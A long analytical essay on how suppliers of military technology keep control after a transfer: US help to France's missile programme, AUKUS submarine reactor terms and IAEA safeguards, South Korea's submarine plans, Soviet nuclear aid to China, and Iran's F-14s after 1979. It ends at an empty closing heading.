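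A dispute over an advanced American computer also shows how little leverage a single item could provide. France ordered the machine for weapons design after Kissinger promised to consider the request sympathetically. When Giscard raised the purchase in August 1975, Ford and Kissinger suggested that the sale might be possible if it coincided with a foreign policy success. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that one computer gave Washington enough leverage to change French policy on nuclear exports. IBM, a rival manufacturer that officials had told not to sell such machines to the French weapons programme, also objected to the sale. Kissinger was still seeking a decision from Ford in May 1976.

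### How control slipped

Kissinger wanted his own staff to approve every meeting with the French. But the Pentagon employed the experts who met them, and many of those experts wanted the programme to succeed. The French also talked to both offices and told Pentagon officials about some of their White House conversations, which let them compare what each office had said. Sonnenfeldt tried to stop this.

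In the autumn of 1974, French technicians informally told a Pentagon official what further help they wanted, although the two governments had agreed that such requests should first come from Giscard's office. Jean-Laurens Delpech, who ran French arms procurement, later believed that Scowcroft and Sonnenfeldt had approved negative guidance. Sonnenfeldt had to tell one of Delpech's aides that the White House had promised only to look at the problem.

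The Pentagon also made promises that were hard to back out of. Around the end of 1974 it accepted samples of French re-entry vehicle materials, hoping for permission to expose them to a nuclear test in Nevada. Ford prohibited the exposure in June 1975, but in September the Pentagon asked to test the samples anyway without telling the French. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt supported the request but warned that it would be extremely difficult to stop an enthusiastic official from passing on the result, since the French needed only "a simple confirmation" that the materials were acceptable. Kissinger approved the test. In May 1976 Rumsfeld suggested waiting before telling Giscard about it, but Ford refused.

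Informal conversations between scientists were even harder to control. Richard Ullman, the Princeton political scientist who revealed the programme in 1989, interviewed more than 100 former officials. According to the Wilson Center, they had no confidence that anyone knew what American scientists had told French colleagues over meals once the scientists were allowed to talk.

Secrecy also made onward transfer harder to police. Galley promised that no written trace of the assistance would remain, and the French planned to present American advice to their own engineers as conclusions from French tests. Engineers who did not know an idea was American could not have known they needed American consent to share it. Washington would also have struggled to prove a breach without admitting to the programme.

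### The evidence on warhead guidance

Ullman wrote that the United States had given France negative guidance on warheads. His interviews indicated that American help began in 1973, and he thought the collaboration was probably most intense during Jimmy Carter's presidency, from 1977 to 1981.

The documents that William Burr later collected confirm much of this story but place its start earlier, in 1970–71. They also show that Galley directly asked for negative guidance in 1973 and that American officials planned to begin that October, but they do not show that anyone delivered it. A Pentagon official described the subject as essentially dormant at the end of 1974. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975) records that in November 1975 American officials told a French representative that the Atomic Energy Act left them no authority to help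 with that part of the warhead.

Ullman and Burr could both be right. Carter might have approved the guidance later, or scientists might have given it without approval. Official papers are good evidence of what presidents authorised, but they are unlikely to record a remark at dinner. Former officials could remember such remarks, but some of Ullman's sources got dates wrong or did not know about important decisions. French law restricts access to records that could spread nuclear weapons knowledge, so historians have had to rely largely on American sources.

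Giscard mentioned negative guidance in his 1991 memoirs. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French nuclear analyst Bruno Tertrais treats Burr's documents as confirmation that Washington used the technique. The documents don't establish that, although the memoirs make it more likely that some guidance reached France.

### The dispute over its legality

Ullman argued that the programme had "almost certainly" violated American law. The White House and State Department denied this in a joint statement the day his article appeared. They called the cooperation "entirely consistent" with the Atomic Energy Act and objected to the word "covert", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. They relied on the 1961 agreement with France, which they said the two countries had suspended in 1966 and resumed in 1972.

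The denial is convincing for most of the missile work. The 1961 agreement covered the operation of delivery systems and protection against the effects of nuclear weapons. Ullman conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges had mostly avoided weapon design. But Burr's documents show missile talks in June 1971, a year before cooperation officially resumed.

The agreement would not have covered advice on designing warheads. Kissinger told Galley in 1973 that critiques did not need approval from Congress, but two years later he advised Ford that help with warhead design did. He and his staff evidently did not trust the distinction between critiques and design help enough to act on it. If American scientists did give this advice, the White House did not explain in its statement why it was legal.

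Tertrais thinks Washington may have violated the spirit of the law on some issues, and at times the letter. In his account, a 1985 amendment to the 1961 agreement broadened the nuclear exchanges and brought them into line with American law. The White House said the amendment allowed the two countries to share certain classified information on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities and installations. The two countries updated it in 1996, as they prepared for a ban on nuclear tests.

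### How independent France remained

Galley told Schlesinger that France could have bought American missiles as Britain did, but had chosen to make everything it needed for its defence itself. France needed American help only to avoid losing time and money on false starts. He hoped that with this help France could have weapons in 1978 or 1979 that it would otherwise not have until 1984.

The 1974 freeze was a modest test of this claim. France lost access to new subjects and the Pentagon planned to slow the existing help, but French factories could still make missiles and French engineers kept what they had learned. Tertrais argues that France remained more independent than Britain ever was, technically, industrially and operationally. He adds that, as far as the public knows, Washington never gave France a warhead design or anything similar that France could not have developed alone.

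His comparison with Britain is persuasive, although France's early bombers relied on American tankers. If American help had ended completely, the next French missiles would probably have been later, heavier or less reliable, but France could still have built them.

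## Nuclear submarines for Australia under AUKUS

Australia is to own and command nuclear-powered submarines, but the reactors will arrive sealed, and it has promised not to make fuel for them. This is nearly the opposite of the French arrangement, in which France took American advice and kept the ability to build its own weapons.

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021, and Australia dropped a contract for French diesel-electric submarines. The nuclear-powered submarines it will receive instead will carry only conventional weapons. American law has allowed sales of submarine reactors since 1958 because the substantial progress condition does not cover military reactors, but the United States had previously shared its submarine reactors only with Britain. An agreement signed in November 2021 let the three countries exchange information. A broader one,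 signed on 5 August 2024, also allows transfers of reactors and fuel. It replaced the earlier agreement on 17 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

### The plan and its progress

From 2027, up to four American submarines and one British submarine will take turns operating from HMAS Stirling, a naval base in Western Australia, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements*. These boats will stay under American and British command while Australians learn to maintain and run them. The first will be USS *Colorado*, according to Ceder (2026) in *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*.

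The United States then plans to sell Australia Virginia-class submarines, starting in 2032. Finally, Australia will build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, at Osborne in South Australia, using a British design that includes American technology. It hopes to have the first in the early 2040s. Britain will use the same design and expects to start production in 2027 (Thomas, *UK confirms SSN-AUKUS will start production in 2027*, 2026). In February 2026, British and Australian ministers noted progress in making reactors for both navies (Australian Department of Defence, *Australia-UK Defence Industry Dialogue*, 2026).

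Australia originally expected to buy three to five Virginia-class submarines, some of them new. In May 2026, the three defence ministers announced in the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting* that Australia could instead buy three that were already in service. They said this would simplify supplies and maintenance. American shipyards would also not have to build a new submarine for Australia, but a used one has fewer years of fuel left.

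Australia has committed A$368 billion to AUKUS over three decades, including billions for British and American production, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marles Says CBO Is Wrong About AUKUS Submarine Sales* (2026). In 2023, when Congress was considering a bill to authorise the sale of two submarines, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that they would sell for $3 billion each, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Values U.S. Sub Sales To Australia At $3 Billion Each*.

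The Pentagon reviewed AUKUS in 2025, after Trump's return to office had made Australians unsure whether he would honour it. The review finished in December, and the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025) records the defence ministers' promise to move "full steam ahead". A month later the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found little sign that anyone had examined alternatives, according to Defense Daily's *CRS Report Says ‘Little Indication’ Alternatives To AUKUS Were Examined*. Under one alternative, the U.S. Navy would keep the submarines and operate them from Australian bases, while Australia spent its money on other forces. Australia would get some of the protection without any transfer, but it would have no say over where the submarines went.

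### American shipyards and the president's certificate

The greatest threat to the plan is a shortage of submarines. The U.S. Navy bought two Virginia-class boats a year from 2011 to 2024, but shipyards have built them more slowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). In the September quarter of 2026 the average was still about 1.1 a year, according to Head Topics' *US Virginia-class submarine production stays at 1.1 per year despite AUKUS claims*. American officials had earlier said they would need 2.3 a year to supply both Australia and their own navy. If the rate stayed at 1.1 for six years, the yards would finish about seven boats instead of the fourteen needed.

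On 20 November 2026 the Congressional Budget Office concluded that the sales would leave the U.S. Navy with fewer attack submarines for many years, possibly until 2060. Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, replied that the office was wrong and that production was increasing. Jonathan Mead, who heads the Australian Submarine Agency, told the Australian Senate that the build rate had risen 10% in 2026 and should rise another 10% in 2027. Even if he is right and the rate keeps growing by 10% a year, it would take more than six years to rise from 1.1 boats a year to two. The U.S. Navy expects to reach that rate in 2032, the year of the first transfer.

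Other officials are more optimistic. Rear Admiral Chris Cavano, who commands the American submarine force in the Pacific, said AUKUS was going to plan and was ahead in some areas, according to UA.News' *Rear Adm. Cavano*, but he did not specify which. Preparations at the Australian base do seem to be on time, but that is little indication of whether the United States will have submarines to spare.

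In December 2023, Congress authorised the sale of up to three submarines to Australia, but required the president to certify at least 270 days before a transfer that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities. The president must also certify that the United States is investing enough in submarines to meet both countries' needs, and that Australia can operate the boats. The winner of the 2028 presidential election will make that decision for a transfer in 2032.

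The budget office's forecast would make it hard to certify that the sale does no harm. A president who wanted to go ahead could argue that Australian boats and an Australian base would make up for the loss, while one who did not could decline to sign. Australia would have no legal claim to the submarines in either case.

### The terms of the 2024 agreement

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2024) contains the full text of the agreement, which allows Britain and the United States to transfer reactors but does not oblige them to. In an accompanying, legally non-binding understanding, they promise to make their best efforts and not to withhold things unreasonably. The understanding also provides that cooperation must not degrade their own naval reactor programmes, which gives either supplier a justification for putting its own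 fleet first. Britain got a firmer commitment in the Polaris Sales Agreement.

| Term | Article | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel comes only inside complete, welded power units | IV, Annex B | Physical |
| Australia uses no other source of naval fuel, unless all three countries agree | VI.D | Legal, but it creates a supply limit |
| Australia does not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it for propulsion | VI.D | Legal; keeps the supply limit in place |
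| Restrictions on information also cover whatever the recipient derives from it | VI.B | Legal |
| Onward transfer needs the written agreement of all three countries | IX.C | Legal |
| Computers that process reactor information must meet American standards | Annex A | Legal, with physical effects |
| Britain and the United States can stop cooperation and demand material back if Australia breaks its non-proliferation duties | VI.H | Supply (stopping deliveries) and legal (returning items) |
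| After a material breach or termination, the other countries can demand return or destruction | XIII.D | Legal |
| Any country can leave on one year's notice | XIII.B | Supply |
| The agreement expires at the end of 2075, but most restrictions continue | XIII.A, XIII.E | Legal |

American law requires such agreements to include the right to demand material back if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The three governments extended this right to cases where the recipient withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or seriously breaches the treaty or the inspection agreements.

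### Welded power units

The supplier will deliver the submarine's power unit, where the nuclear chain reaction takes place, welded shut with highly enriched uranium inside. The fuel should last for the life of the submarine, so Australia will never need to open the unit or build a fuel factory. Of all the terms in these nuclear agreements, this arrangement comes closest to letting a customer use an AI model without holding its weights. In 1958, by contrast, the United States gave Britain the information to manufacture the reactor it bought.

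The agreement also limits the total fuel to what the agreed number of submarines needs, so Australia cannot stockpile it. Britain and the United States may not give Australia any information important to enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel.

Once the reactor has run, radiation adds to the protection the seal provides. Anyone who cut open a used unit would need heavy shielding and remote handling equipment, and then a chemical plant to separate the uranium. The fuel in a new unit is much less radioactive, so the risk of theft or diversion is greatest between the unit's arrival at the Australian shipyard and the reactor's first start. Used Virginia-class boats avoid this risk because their reactors have already run.

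But sealing a lifetime's fuel into the reactor weakens the supply limit. A reactor that needs new fuel every ten years gives the supplier a regular opportunity to refuse. Once Australia has a submarine fuelled for life, neither supplier can stop the submarine from running by withholding uranium. They could still withhold spare parts, software and technical help, as the United States could with Trident, but doing so would take longer to have an effect, and Australia might find substitutes for some of them.

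When a submarine retires, its power unit will still contain highly enriched uranium, along with some plutonium produced by the reactor. Australia must store and dispose of this waste at sites that all three countries have approved, and may not reprocess it. These duties continue after 2075. By then, some of the fuel may have spent years in storage, becoming less radioactive and easier to handle, so protecting it will depend increasingly on guards, inspections and promises.

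Australia promises not to enrich uranium for submarines and not to enrich anything it receives under the agreement, but the agreement does not bar it from enriching other uranium for civilian power stations. A future government could build a civilian enrichment plant under inspection without breaching the agreement, although the plant would give Australia a possible route to submarine fuel, or to a bomb, that it now lacks.

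### Controls on knowledge

Australia will learn a great deal even though the reactors are sealed, because its crews must operate them, its engineers must maintain the equipment around them, and its officials must regulate their safety. The agreement therefore includes detailed rules on information, several of which close gaps in earlier arrangements.

Unlike the 1958 agreement with Britain, the AUKUS agreement clearly covers knowledge the recipient works out for itself. If an Australian engineer improves a pump by studying American drawings, the improvement falls under the same restrictions as the drawings. The country that supplied the information gets worldwide ownership of any resulting invention, while Australia keeps a free licence for government and defence purposes. Under the 1958 agreement, Britain could keep the domestic rights to such an invention.

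This rule will affect Australia more than it would have affected Britain. British scientists could point to work they had done before American help arrived, but Australia has never built a naval reactor. Nearly everything its engineers know about naval reactors will come from its partners or from work based on what those partners supplied.

The agreement also treats the United States as the supplier of any information that Britain received from it under the 1958 agreement and then passes to Australia. Washington could therefore claim rights over parts of a submarine that Britain designs and Australia builds, much as it had a say over the British submarines for Canada. Onward transfer under AUKUS requires the written consent of all three countries, which leaves less room for argument about whether Britain could act alone.

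Every computer that handles reactor information, whether in Adelaide or Derby, must meet the requirements of the American naval reactor programme. This is more useful than a general promise to keep secrets because security staff can inspect the machines. Australia must also report and investigate any loss of information. Officials must decide separately whether each person may see reactor information, even if that person already has a security clearance.

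Even in conversation, anyone sharing classified reactor information must first state its classification level. The spoken advice to France had come with no such statement. The rule cannot stop careless talk, but it makes it harder for people to claim afterwards that they did not know the information was classified.

Under the 2025 treaty between Britain and Australia, both governments must also ensure that Australians on exchange do not help to make nuclear weapons, and must have arrangements to prevent their exposure to information about making them (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Nuclear-Powered Submarine Partnership and Collaboration Agreement*, 2025). This precaution matters because Britain, unlike Australia, runs a nuclear weapons programme as well as a naval reactor programme.

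### Return and destruction

Australia will buy its reactors and fuel, but Britain and the United States can stop cooperating and require the return of any material or equipment if Australia leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, explodes a nuclear device or seriously breaches its inspection agreements. This right continues after the agreement expires.

Under a separate clause, if any of the three countries seriously breaches the agreement or ends it, each of the others can require the return or destruction of what it supplied, including information. A country does not gain this right by leaving. If the United States left after giving a year's notice, and Australia had kept its promises, the United States could not use the clause to demand back the reactors in the submarines it had supplied.

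However, the wording does not limit the demand to the country at fault. Read literally, it would let the United States require Australia to return American equipment if Britain ended the agreement, even though Australia had done nothing wrong. The three governments expect to consult before any of them declares a breach or gives notice, and the United States would have little reason to make this demand of a friendly Australia. But the agreement provides no court or arbitrator to settle a dispute.

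Either clause would be more useful for recovering a submarine than for recovering information. Australia could not copy a submarine, and a submarine is too large to keep secretly. Recovering one would still require Australia's cooperation, since no supplier is likely to seize a submarine from an armed navy, and a government that had decided to build a nuclear weapon would have the strongest reason to refuse. Nobody can really give information back, so either clause would mainly make its later use unlawful.

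### The safeguards problem

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries like Australia from having nuclear weapons but does not ban other military uses of nuclear energy. Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement therefore allows it to remove submarine fuel from normal inspection, under an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A government could abuse this gap to divert the fuel to a bomb.

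American and British submarines make the problem harder because their uranium is enriched highly enough for weapons. Inspectors usually confirm that nuclear material is present by measuring it. But the amount, shape and composition of the fuel would reveal how the reactor works, and the AUKUS agreement requires all three countries to protect such information from the IAEA. The countries must also ensure that Australia can give the agency enough other information and access to do its job. Inspectors therefore have to confirm, without learning exactly what is inside a container, that nobody has removed weapon-usable uranium from it. Submarines can also spend months at sea, where inspectors cannot visit.

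Welding the units shut makes monitoring easier. Inspectors could identify each unit when it arrives, attach seals that show tampering, and check the seals whenever the submarine returns to port. They could also look for the facilities that Australia would need to turn the fuel into a weapon. Australia has one research reactor and no nuclear power stations, so it would have trouble explaining a plant for separating uranium from used fuel. But if inspectors cannot measure the fuel at the beginning, they will probably have to rely on the supplier's statement of how much there was.

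Before Australia concludes an Article 14 arrangement with the IAEA, it and its two suppliers, Britain and the United States, must all agree that the arrangement protects reactor secrets, sets a high non-proliferation standard and does not unduly interfere with the use of the submarines. These aims conflict, because inspectors who could measure more would also learn more about the reactor design. The rule also gives Britain and the United States something close to a veto over how their own customer is inspected. The main protection against abuse is that the IAEA must also accept the arrangement.

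No country has yet concluded an Article 14 arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia and Brazil, which is building its own nuclear submarine, are negotiating one each. Australia cannot receive any reactor fuel until it has an arrangement, so the transfer planned for 2032 depends on its talks with the IAEA as well as on American shipyards.

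### China's objections and the reply

China has repeatedly placed AUKUS on the agenda of the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency. China objects to nuclear-weapon states giving weapon-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, and argues that all member states should help decide how to inspect the uranium. It also has a military reason to object, since the submarines would probably operate against its navy in a war.

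Sonia Farrey, a British diplomat, replied for all three AUKUS countries on 10 September 2026. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), she said that the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had foreseen naval reactors, and that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment if they are not for weapons and meet the relevant safeguards. She said the IAEA was entitled to hold direct, confidential talks with Australia, and accused China of political interference in them. She also denied that the IAEA's board would be bypassed, and promised that the finished arrangement would come to it "for appropriate action".

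Farrey's case is strong on the law, because the treaty's bans concern weapons and Article 14 expressly provides for other military uses. It is less reassuring about procedure, because "appropriate action" could mean a vote to approve the arrangement or only that the board takes note of it. The first arrangement is also likely to influence later ones, so other countries have a reasonable interest in its terms even if they have no right to join the talks.

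The precedent worries many non-proliferation specialists who do not share China's hostility to AUKUS. Australia is a low risk because it has no enrichment plant and shows no sign of wanting a bomb. But another government could ask for the same exemption and use uranium from its own enrichment plant, with no foreign supplier to weld the reactor shut or demand anything back. Britain and the United States can set strict terms for Australia, but they cannot make the IAEA refuse exemptions to countries that have not accepted similar terms.

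### The Australian argument over sovereignty

Australian ministers call the future fleet sovereign, and it will be in how it is used. The 2025 treaty with Britain leaves each country to decide how to use its own submarines. Australian crews will operate Australia's submarines under Australian orders, and neither AUKUS agreement requires Australia to join an American war.

The same treaty gives Britain and Australia a common submarine design. Australia takes part in the design work, but Britain leads it and has final approval. Australia will also be unable to make its own reactors or fuel. In the terms British politicians have used for Trident, Australia should have independence of operation but very little independence of acquisition.

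An Australian parliamentary committee supported the 2024 agreement after four hearings and 260 submissions, according to the Australian Parliament's *AUKUS treaty*. The government had not consulted the public before signing, because the subject concerned national security. Former prime ministers Paul Keating and Malcolm Turnbull have argued that AUKUS makes Australia too dependent on the United States.

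In November 2026, the Australia Institute, a think tank, published *Surrendering Australia*, the findings of a four-month inquiry. The inquiry recommended cancelling the submarines and changing Australia's relations with both the United States and China, according to nuclear-news' *Public Inquiry into AUKUS recommends recalibrating Australia’s relationship with the US* (2026). A poll for the institute found that only 16% of Australian voters considered the United States a close friend. One of the five commissioners also runs the institute, so the inquiry is better evidence of the critics' case than of what a neutral body would conclude.

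Critics' greatest fear is that the submarines would draw Australia into a war over Taiwan. In 2025 American officials reportedly pressed Australia to say what it would do in such a war, and Australian ministers refused to commit in advance. This suggests that Washington hopes for something in return and that Australia can still refuse to promise it. American submarines based near Perth may limit Australia's choices more than its own submarines do, because China could attack the base even if Australia wanted to stay out of the war.

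American leverage over Australia will be greatest before the first delivery. Australia's current submarines are ageing, it has already paid large sums, and it would struggle to find other submarines quickly if a president refused to certify the sale. American leverage will fall after delivery, because each submarine will have enough fuel for its whole service life, and rise again when Australia needs new boats. Cancelling AUKUS would reduce Australia's dependence on the United States but not end it, because Australia's diesel-electric submarines also carry American torpedoes and combat systems.

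### South Korea's different model

The United States approved a South Korean plan for nuclear-powered submarines in November 2025. South Korea unveiled the project in May 2026 and hopes to launch the first boat in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). Like Australia, South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so some of the legal questions are the same, but the proposed controls are quite different.

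South Korea plans to design and build its own reactors, and to make their fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, whereas nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to over 90%. Welds protect Australia's fuel, but the main safeguard for South Korea's would be that it needs further enrichment before anyone could make a practical bomb from it. The provider would have much less control over knowledge, since South Korean engineers would understand the whole reactor. The provider might keep more control over supply, because reactors that use such fuel often need refuelling and South Korea does not enrich its own uranium.

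The United States has agreed to this type of fuel, but the two governments have not decided who will provide it, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. Progress on inspection could therefore become a condition of supply, as it already is for Australia.

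In September, South Korea formally asked to begin Article 14 talks (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). The first technical meeting took place on 8 October. At the IAEA board on 18 November, China's ambassador, Li Song, called South Korea's plan the second case, after AUKUS, of transferring nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes. He repeated that all member states should decide how the IAEA would monitor the fuel. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate.

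Inspectors will have more to watch in South Korea than in Australia. South Korea has a large civilian nuclear industry and plans its own naval fuel factory. North Korea's arsenal also gives the country a reason to want nuclear weapons, and polls have often found that most South Koreans would support building them.

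## Recipients that became rivals: China and Iran

A nuclear submarine can serve for more than thirty years, and some alliances end sooner. The Soviet Union helped China start building nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but by 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. The United States sold Iran its newest fighter aircraft in 1974, but by 1980 the two countries had no diplomatic relations. Both providers cut off their help when relations soured, so these cases are good evidence of what a provider can still control after a recipient becomes a rival.

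### The 1957 accord between Moscow and Beijing

Soviet nuclear aid to China began with civilian research. In April 1954 the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, Igor Kurchatov, and the minister responsible for the programme proposed giving China a small reactor and other research equipment, to match what the United States was doing for scientists in Western Europe. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa 2019) points out that a second letter from Kurchatov and his colleagues also looked beyond civilian uses, and saw great political significance in helping China, Poland and Czechoslovakia join the atomic powers. The Soviet Union agreed to supply the reactor in April 1955, three months after Mao Zedong's government had decided to build a bomb.

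Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was more cautious about weapons. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to argue that he traded nuclear technology for Mao's political support. He agreed to civilian aid during the power struggle that followed Stalin's death. Mao backed him when rivals tried to remove him in June 1957, and Khrushchev then agreed to help with weapons as well.

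The Soviet Union and China signed the weapons accord on 15 October 1957. Moscow promised a sample atomic bomb with blueprints, uranium enrichment equipment, missiles to study and help designing a test site. Khrushchev had less reason to keep the agreement once his position at home was secure.

Moscow tried to control the transfer mainly by limiting what its specialists taught. The bomb designers who visited Beijing in the summer of 1958 could explain only a 1951 design, and each could discuss only his own part of it. In 1959 a Soviet general training Chinese missile troops had orders to lecture only on equipment that had already arrived. When he asked whether he could go further, his commander told him not to answer Chinese questions at all. Other advisers had no clear instructions, and some were so afraid of revealing secrets that they repeated what the Chinese could read in newspapers.

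These rules protected the newest Soviet technology, but older technology was valuable to a country new to missiles. The R-2 missiles that arrived by train in December 1957 had already left Soviet service. Qian Xuesen, the American-trained scientist who ran China's missile academy, told Chinese soldiers that the R-2 was a teaching tool and would help them "avoid detours". By July 1958, 1,357 of them had learned to use it.

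### The missing bomb and the departing advisers

In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao would draw the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. China also recovered an unexploded American Sidewinder missile and at first would not let the Soviets examine it. When China handed the missile over, a crucial sensor was missing. Shen and Xia believe that these quarrels led Khrushchev to withhold the sample bomb.

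Soviet officials stalled for months before admitting this. They asked China to build a special storeroom, then complained that it was not secure enough. By one Russian account, the sample had sat in sealed railway wagons for about half a year while guards waited for an order to send it.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it would not deliver the sample atomic bomb for now, because the news might wreck talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. It offered to reconsider in about two years. The letter, held in the Wilson Center's digital archive, also promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp. But Mao wanted weapons of his own, and China later code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the letter.

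At first Khrushchev meant the refusal only as a warning, and the Soviets continued to supply other military technology. After an angry meeting between Soviet and Chinese leaders in October 1959, Moscow slowed its deliveries and restricted what its specialists could say. By 23 August 1960 it had withdrawn all its specialists from the Chinese nuclear industry. They took important blueprints home, although some left documents with their Chinese colleagues.

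| Part of the programme | What China had when the Soviets left |
|---|---|
| Trained people | About 260 with training or experience in nuclear engineering and design, among many others |
| Uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou | A largely complete plant |
| Reactor for making plutonium | Foundations |
| Plant for extracting plutonium | No final decision to build |
| Missiles | Samples of several types and trained crews |
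| Sample bomb and its technical data | Nothing |

The Soviets had promised to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects. Only nine were complete by September 1960, and China had to shut down another nine because it lacked Soviet equipment and materials. The description of the Lanzhou plant comes from China's official history, quoted by Ichikawa, which generally stresses how little the Soviets helped. Its statement that the most important plant was almost finished is therefore fairly strong evidence.

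### How much time the aid saved

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Thirteen days earlier, Khrushchev had told Japanese visitors that China could do so because the Soviets had supplied the equipment and taught it how to build a bomb.

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disputes the claim by Soviet leaders and scientists that their help saved China at least 15 years. China built its bomb in less than ten years, so the claim implies that it would have needed about 25 without help. This seems too long for a country with several excellent physicists and a government willing to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. China tested a hydrogen bomb on 28 December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic test. According to Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, China took this step without foreign help and faster than any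 of the other four recognised nuclear states.

The opposite claim, that China did not depend on Soviet aid, is also too strong. It relies on a study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets stopped helping. But a programme may survive the end of aid because it has already received most of the help it needed. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it signed with Moscow. They do not estimate how much later the test would have been.

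They also give no figure for how long the cut-off delayed the bomb, although they think it may have slowed China considerably. The Soviet letter of June 1959 suggests a rough upper limit. Moscow estimated that China would need at least two more years to produce material for a bomb, so the earliest possible date for a bomb was about June 1961. China held its test three years and four months later. If the Soviet estimate was right, the cut-off cannot have caused a longer delay than that. The delay it caused was probably shorter, because the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward also affected the programme and left members of it starving.

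American intelligence analysts expected China to have more trouble than it did. In the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62*, from April 1962, they judged that even a complete halt in Soviet aid would only have delayed China's weapons programmes. They thought the first test would probably come after 1963, perhaps by several years. They doubted that Lanzhou could produce weapon-grade uranium before 1965 or that China would have hydrogen bombs in the 1960s, and they were wrong on both points. They struggled to predict what China could do without the Soviets partly because, as they admitted, they knew little about what the Soviets had supplied.

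### American fighters in revolutionary Iran

Iran's last shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, wanted a fighter that could stop Soviet reconnaissance aircraft from flying over Iran. In 1974 he ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats and long-range Phoenix missiles for about $2 billion, according to Task & Purpose. The Americans removed some classified electronics before delivery, as 19FortyFive reports, but trained Iranian pilots, radar officers and maintenance crews. The first aircraft arrived in January 1976. Iran had received 79 by the revolution in early 1979, and the United States kept the last one.

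After the revolution, American parts and technical support stopped. Washington froze Iranian assets and banned trade, and many of its allies imposed their own restrictions, as The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* describes. The new Iranian government also imprisoned or dismissed many of its American-trained F-14 pilots, according to The Space Review. Iran needed experienced pilots again when Iraq invaded in September 1980.

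During the war that followed, American estimates usually put the number of working F-14s at 15 to 20, and sometimes below ten. Iranian mechanics stripped parts from some aircraft to keep others flying. Iran claimed to have many more in service, and it did fly 25 over Tehran on 11 February 1985. The two sides' figures may be compatible, since an air force can prepare 25 aircraft for one parade without being able to keep 25 ready for combat every day. It is harder to tell how well the aircraft fought because, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats*, officials repeatedly altered the air force's records for political, religious and personal reasons.

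According to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2006), Iran could more easily buy parts for its older American fighters, the F-4 and F-5, because many countries flew them. Only the United States and Iran flew the F-14, so almost every genuine spare part for it had to come from American stocks. This should have made the embargo unusually effective.

Iran still obtained parts from American stocks. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran weapons and parts, partly to win the release of American hostages in Lebanon. These sales included F-14 parts, according to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*. Independent dealers could also buy surplus parts from the American government and sell them to Iran. In 1988 federal agents in New York arrested a man accused of trying to buy F-14 engine parts, according to The National Interest's *Is Iran the World's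 Biggest F-14 Tomcat Fan?* Iranian engineers copied other parts.

The U.S. Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006. The Pentagon then had the remaining spare parts destroyed and many of the aircraft shredded, to keep them out of Iranian hands. Even this did not completely stop the trade. In 2007 police arrested a man from Long Island for sending F-14 and F-5 parts to Malaysia on their way to Tehran, according to The National Interest's *What Do Iran and Top Gun Have in Common?*

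Estimates of how many of Iran's F-14s survived vary widely. The National Interest counted 40 to 43, about 20 of them fully usable. Trench Art reported during Israel's air campaign in 2025 that roughly four dozen remained but only a dozen were usually active. Asianet Newsable put the total at 20 to 25, with fewer than a dozen fully working. Jalopnik put it at no more than ten in early 2024. Some of these counts probably include wrecks that Iran kept for parts. The lower estimates of working aircraft are more plausible for recent years, and a dozen would be about 15% of the original fleet.

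War losses and age also contributed to this decline. Iran lost 12 to 16 F-14s in the war with Iraq, and the rest were almost fifty years old. Israeli drones destroyed two more in June 2025. Air strikes have very likely ended the F-14's service in Iran, according to 19FortyFive, although nobody outside the country knows exactly how many were left.

### What the cut-offs achieved

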